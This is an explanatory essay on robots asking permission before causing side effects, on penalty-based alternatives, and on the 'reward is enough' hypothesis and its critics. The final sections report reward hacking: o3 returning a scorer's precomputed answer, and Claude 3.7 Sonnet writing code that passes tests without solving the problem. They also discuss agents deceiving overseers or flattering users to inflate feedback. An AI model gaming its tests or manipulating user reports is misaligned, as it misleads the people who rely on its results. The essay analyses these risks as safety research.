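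In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across the building. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. The next two fastest go through a room where the robot must push aside one of two boxes, which may hold something fragile, and then open a door. A slower route goes around the boxes, but the robot still has to open the door. The robot knows it may change its own position and the switch, but it doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, the boxes or the doors.

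Many unknown features aren't worth asking about. A feature is relevant only if the robot's best plan would change it under some combination of answers. To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it may change anything, and that plan crosses the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off-limits, and repeats this with combinations of the features it has found until no new ones appear. The relevant features are the carpet, two boxes and one door. No best plan changes a third box or an outside door, so they are irrelevant.

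### Choosing one question

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user once and ask about two features. It also has a safe detour that takes 20 steps. The carpet route takes 8, the routes that move box 1 and box 2 take 10 and 11, and the route around the boxes takes 13. (These numbers are only for illustration.) For each pair of features, the robot imagines the answers that would make it most regret not having asked about a different pair:

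| Asks about | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Carpet locked, door and box 1 free: takes 13 steps instead of 10 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Carpet locked, door and box 1 free: takes 20 steps instead of 10 | 10 |
| Door and box 1 | Carpet free, door locked: takes 20 steps instead of 8 | 12 |

The minimax-regret query is the one with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is the carpet and the door. The other three pairs have worst-case losses of 10 or 12 steps. Asking about a box without also asking about the door is pointless, because both routes that move a box also need the door.

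Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finds such a query, and tested it in 1,500 simulated trials. A robot had to cross a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search with much less computation. A greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions worked well. The algorithm's advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

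The algorithm is proven to find the best query, so the trials mainly show how much time it saves and when methods that need less computation are good enough. The trials had no human users, so they don't show whether people would find the questions helpful.

### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot doesn't have one yet. The robot begins with a probability that each feature is free to change. It then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

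Their smallest example has three relevant features. Suppose both routes to the switch cross a carpet, and then one route requires moving a box and the other requires opening a door. The carpet is free with probability 0.5, and the box and the door are each free with probability 0.6.

An obvious approach is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is the box. If the box is free, one question about the carpet settles the matter. If it is locked, the robot asks about the door, and then about the carpet if the door is free. The expected number of questions is

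1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.6) = 2.24

It is better to ask about the carpet first. Half the time it is locked, and the robot can stop because both routes need it. Otherwise the robot asks about the box, and asks about the door only if the box is locked:

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

The carpet is a good thing to ask about first because either answer is useful. Zhang and colleagues generalized this. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs to find a locked feature on every route. To find a safe plan, it needs to find a free feature in every set of features that could block all the routes. Here those sets are the carpet alone, and the box and door together. Their simpler rule scores each question by its expected progress towards both goals. The carpet scores 0.75, and the box and the door score 0.5 each.

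This rule can still lead to a poor choice of first question. If the carpet is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, the rule starts with the carpet and needs 2.71 questions on average. A rule that takes more computation, because it also includes the probability that a safe plan exists, starts with the box and needs 2.09.

In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules asked nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy and beat the simpler alternatives. Computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule took. The rule that needs more computation also came closest to the ideal in a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to search for relevant routes and blocking sets.

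### What the guarantee covers

The methods need a complete model of how actions change the world and a list of features that the user understands. They also assume that the user's answer about one feature carries no information about another. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each additional relevant feature.

In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues answered the worry about computation by pointing out that a robot can use shortcuts to choose its questions, because its safety depends on the plan it finally carries out. A poor question may waste the user's time or leave the robot on a slow route, but it doesn't give the robot permission to change anything.

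This is a good answer for the questions. But the robot must still compute its final plan under the full restrictions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that approximate planners for large problems may not guarantee safety. The reply also doesn't help if the robot's model is bad. If the cat isn't on the robot's list of features, the robot cannot ask about it, and the rule that unknown means locked does not protect it. Dependence between features can also cause trouble. A user might allow the robot to leave either of two doors open, but not both, since the cat could then get out. Zhang and colleagues discuss richer questions for such cases, but these require checking many more combinations.

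Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, raise a different objection, that the methods of Zhang and colleagues cannot weigh side effects against finishing the job or the time it takes. If every route has a forbidden side effect, the robot stops, although the user might prefer a slightly dirty rug to an unfinished job. A user might also accept some dirt if avoiding it made the job take ten times as long.

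### Penalties instead of questions

Another approach lets the robot cause side effects but subtracts a penalty for them from its reward. The robot compares the world with a baseline, such as the state in which it started. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two ways to measure the difference. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, is based on which states the robot can no longer reach. The robot is penalized for breaking a vase, for example, because it cannot restore it. Attainable utility, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures how much the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed.

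With a penalty, a robot can weigh a side effect against the value of finishing the job without interrupting anyone. But a penalty that ignores what the user wants may discourage welcome changes along with harmful ones. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the robot may also have a reason to stop other people from changing things. And a penalty large enough to protect a fragile box could make the robot take a long detour around a carpet, when it could learn by asking one question that nobody minds it crossing.

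Saisubramanian and colleagues instead have the robot learn the penalty from feedback, while limiting how much performance on its main task it may give up to avoid side effects. They intend this method for harm that is unwelcome but not catastrophic, since the robot might learn about a side effect only by causing it. That is acceptable for dirt on a rug, but the robot needs permission before it risks damaging a box that may hold something irreplaceable.

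## The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

A robot that asks permission before moving a box must recognise boxes, plan routes and understand the answer. AI researchers have usually studied such abilities separately and given each its own objective, such as labelling images correctly. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that a single objective could account for all of them. They hypothesised that an agent's intelligence, and the abilities that make it up, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" in its environment, meaning that the abilities exist because they help the agent earn reward.

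One of the paper's examples is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad, decide where to store them, remember where they are and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Another is a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. It would need language to predict from a conversation that a mess is coming, and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

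Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful reinforcement learner in a rich environment would develop general intelligence by trial and error. The hypothesis could be true even if this conjecture is false. All the squirrel's abilities may serve its hunger even though evolution supplied many of them, and a machine that started from nothing might need more experience than anyone could give it.

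The argument for both claims has three premises:

1. A reward can express a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn as much as possible of even a simple reward.
3. An agent that keeps getting better at earning reward will acquire the abilities that its environment repeatedly demands.

Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, so they do not recommend a particular one. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. They do not guarantee how much experience learning such abilities would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

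Singh's earlier experiments suggest that the choice of reward matters more for limited agents. When rewarded for eating worms, a simulated bird that couldn't see its worm did far worse than one that moved at random. This doesn't contradict the 2021 claim, which is about agents that are good at maximising their reward. But every learner starts out bad at it, and the choice of reward can determine whether it improves.

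### Can one number express every goal?

According to Silver and colleagues, a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods that use several separate rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is instead a special case of several.

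Part of their argument concerns weighted sums. Suppose a kitchen robot has three routines. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. A designer who wants balance would choose the third, but no weighted average ranks it first, because one of the other two always averages at least 5 and the third always averages 4.

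This is a problem for weighted sums, but not for every single-number reward. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced routine gets 4 and the others get 0. But if safety has strict priority, so that no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety, and both vary continuously, no single-number reward can represent the preference.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can change its behaviour almost at once when its owner's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has to learn again. Animals have separate drives too, although evolution selected only for reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a machine might likewise develop several drives while maximising one reward, but they think it more practical to build them in.

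Later in 2021, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Singh co-wrote, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that ignores everything before the current step. One way the paper defines a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if it makes all of those policies optimal and no others.

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner wants one left turn and one right turn per round trip, so the acceptable policies are "left, right" and "right, left".

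If "left, right" (left in room 1, right in room 2) and "right, left" are both optimal from every state, then left and right are both best actions in each room. Each room has the same future value under both policies, because both are optimal, so the robot can combine these actions freely, and "left, left" and "right, right" must also be optimal.

Unequal rewards don't help. Here is one attempt, without discounting:

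| Policy | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Right, left | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Left, left | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Right, right | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The acceptable policies tie, but "left, left" beats them. The two unacceptable policies' totals always add up to the same amount as the two acceptable ones', here 10, so the unacceptable policies can't both score lower.

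Enlarging the state solves this problem, as Abel and colleagues showed in later work. If the state includes the robot's last turn, the reward can favour turning the other way. Using several rewards also works. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can pick out any set of policies that don't involve chance. The robot could earn one kind of point for left turns and another for right turns. It would then have to collect at least one of each per round trip.

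Abel and colleagues found some tasks that no Markov reward could express in nearly every setting they tested. They generated 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. The inexpressible tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

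Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a Markov reward can express. They were examining an older claim of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising a total reward. It concerns which goals rewards can express, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing one. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

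- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

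The value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The two-room task violates the last condition because whether a left turn in room 2 is good depends on what the robot did in room 1.

A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that uses at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A takes 30 minutes and 10 units, while route B takes 20 minutes and 14 units, so the company chooses A. Now suppose half its trips must use route C, which takes 40 minutes and 4 units. B is now the better choice for the other half, because mixing B with C averages 30 minutes and 9 units, while mixing A with C averages 35 minutes and 7 units.

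A reward that changes over time can handle such limits. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021), which Singh also co-authored, covers them along with goals such as spreading an agent's time as evenly as possible over all states. Spreading time evenly may require the agent to act at random, but every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy without randomness, so no fixed reward can single out the right behaviour. In the paper's method, one algorithm keeps adjusting the reward, for example to favour neglected states, while an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the current version. The average of the learner's policies approaches the goal.

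The reward-is-enough hypothesis allows the reward to depend on the agent's whole history and doesn't require that every goal can be expressed as a reward, so none of these results refutes it. They support the modest premise that rewards can express a wide variety of goals, but not the stronger claim that an ordinary Markov reward can express every goal.

### Is the argument circular?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He also considers it circular, because Silver and his co-authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the maximisation of reward. He compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

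Sutton partly conceded the point in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021). He said that an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it.

The claim about particular abilities, however, is not true by definition. The meaning of "minimising hunger" does not imply that a squirrel will have a good memory or bluff its rivals. Silver and colleagues claim that language would arise from a reward chosen for some other purpose, and they set aside the trivial case in which a designer gets correct sentences by rewarding them.

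Evidence could refute this version. Researchers would choose a simple reward, a rich environment and an ability that the reward doesn't mention, such as language. They must choose these in advance, or a defender could answer every failure by calling the environment too simple. If agents came close to the highest achievable reward without language, the environment didn't require it, and the second premise would fail for that case. If language would have earned more reward but strong learners never acquired it, the third premise would be in doubt. Few existing environments would qualify. According to McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides about the paper, the natural world is rich enough but most environments in reinforcement learning research are not.

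Roitblat also cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who warned that some features are by-products. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where its arches meet, are richly decorated, but they are there because the architect chose arches. Some mental abilities may be by-products too, so explaining an ability by reward requires evidence that it raises reward, not just a plausible story about how it could.

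### What systems trained by reward have learned

The best evidence in the 2021 paper comes from board games. Earlier Go researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all these parts of the game, discovered new openings, and learned chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same method. An early version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing itself. In 2017 it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That older program had learned partly from human games.

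Roitblat objects that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. The program never had to discover that it was playing a game, and it couldn't have learned Monopoly. In his view, reward can only select among actions that are already available.

He is right that the evidence is narrow, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge this. But selection can produce something new when an agent can combine actions, as AlphaZero did when it found openings using the moves its designers supplied. The hypothesis also allows for built-in knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may need to run from a lion before it has had time to learn.

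Language models start with much more human knowledge because developers train them to predict human text. Silver and colleagues doubted that predicting text would be enough for the full range of linguistic abilities. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero in 2025, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

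*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites DeepSeek's work and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated another 100 million by interacting with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

One objection is that these systems owe their success to imitation. R1-Zero had learned from human text before its reward training, but its score rose during that training without any further human solutions to imitate, so imitation alone can't explain the improvement. But the training may have worked largely by strengthening methods already in the text. AlphaProof's own proofs outnumbered the human ones by a thousand to one, but it may have needed the human ones to get started. These results are good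 evidence that reward can greatly improve an agent where a computer can check the answers. They don't test whether an agent could acquire language or mathematics from reward without human examples. Silver considers that question important, and said at a 2025 talk reported by Physics World that giving AI existing human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

### A capable agent with the wrong reward

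Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector resembles a thought experiment in AI safety in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. If many different rewards produce similar abilities, as the 2021 paper suggests, a badly chosen reward could produce an agent just as capable as a well-chosen one. Vamplew and colleagues criticise the paper for calling for general intelligence without discussing this danger.

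They would give an agent separate objectives for things like safety, have it defer to a person when it is unsure how to trade them off, and review its behaviour regularly. This would make its choices easier to explain and correct, although they concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers. Separate objectives also cover only the concerns that someone thought to include.

Language models already exploit flaws in their rewards, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write faster code. In one case, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it instead of computing the answer itself. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same year, sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the general problem.

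One response is that developers can train models not to cheat, much as they train them to get the right answer. This should work for flagrant cheating, which is easy to recognise. It is less reassuring for more capable agents, because an agent that discovers new strategies can also discover new ways to cheat. Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, so penalties may even favour cheating that is harder to notice.

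### Rewards from the consequences of actions

Silver and Sutton returned to the choice of reward in 2025, without Singh and Precup. They criticise rewards that depend on a person judging an action before its consequences are known, because the agent then can't discover strategies better than those the person appreciates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. A person's opinion of a cake is a grounded reward if they have eaten it, but an expert's opinion of the recipe is not.

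A fixed signal of this kind would not give users much control, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine signals to suit each user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the network accordingly. This has the same two levels as Singh's search for optimal rewards, with the user's feedback playing the role of the designer's objective.

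*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to the proposal, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, what should happen when two signals conflict, or how to stop the agent from exploiting the reward.

Silver and Sutton expect some safety benefits, according to The Decoder. An agent that keeps learning in the real world could notice unintended consequences and change its behaviour, and slow processes such as medical studies would limit how fast it could advance. Feedback could correct a fitness assistant that recommends too much exercise, because the user would feel tired and report it. But a step count also goes up when someone shakes the tracker, and an agent can raise reported satisfaction by flattering or misleading the user. Feedback is a useful check only if the user notices what has gone wrong and the agent hasn't learned to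 influence the user's reports.
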